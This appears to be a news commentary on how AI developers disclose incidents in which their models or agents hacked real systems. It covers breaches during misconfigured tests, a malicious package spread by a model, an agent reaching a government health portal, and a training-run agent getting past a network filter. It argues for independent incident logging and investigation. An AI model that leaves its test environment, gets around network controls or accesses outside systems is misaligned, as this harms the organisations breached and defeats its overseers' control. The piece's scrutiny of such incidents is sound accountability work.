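Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations. According to Anadolu Agency, the breaches happened during misconfigured tests, and a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic reported the breaches before any of the victims did, but possibly more than three months after the earliest one. On 31 August it announced that it had halted cyber tests with outside partners and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident that was missing from its first count.

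Meta also said that one of its models had hacked a real system before release, and attributed this to a testing partner's misconfiguration. That may well be accurate. OpenAI similarly attributed the Mixpanel breach to a supplier's failure. But Meta's model carried out the attack, and the partner was testing it on Meta's behalf. A fuller account would explain who checked the test environment and why the model continued after leaving it.

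Google confirmed its incident in September, at least three months after it happened and only after journalists had reported it. Outsiders can't know whether Google would have disclosed it otherwise. The victim of a quiet intrusion may not realise that an AI agent was responsible, so sometimes only the developer can explain what happened.

AI developers can be slow to notify victims, even when the victim is a government. In June, an OpenAI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. By contrast, it told Hugging Face on the day it linked that attack to its agents. OpenAI's August report covered only the Hugging Face attack, so readers couldn't use it to judge how many other outside systems its agents had reached.

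OpenAI reported a further incident more quickly. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had published an account and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The September escape did far less damage than the July one, but it came less than a month after OpenAI had published its plan to prevent a repeat. Many of the promised controls were still unfinished, much as Cloudflare's had been when its second outage began.

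In late July, METR had proposed a more regular system in which AI companies would log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. A log would show how common such cases are, which nobody can tell from the few that become public.

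The proposal is less demanding than the NTSB's system for plane crashes. Some critics of the July arrangement want a law that would give outsiders powers like the NTSB's after the worst AI incidents. Without such a law, each company can decide whether to invite investigators, which dates they may examine and whether they may ask about the company's mistakes.
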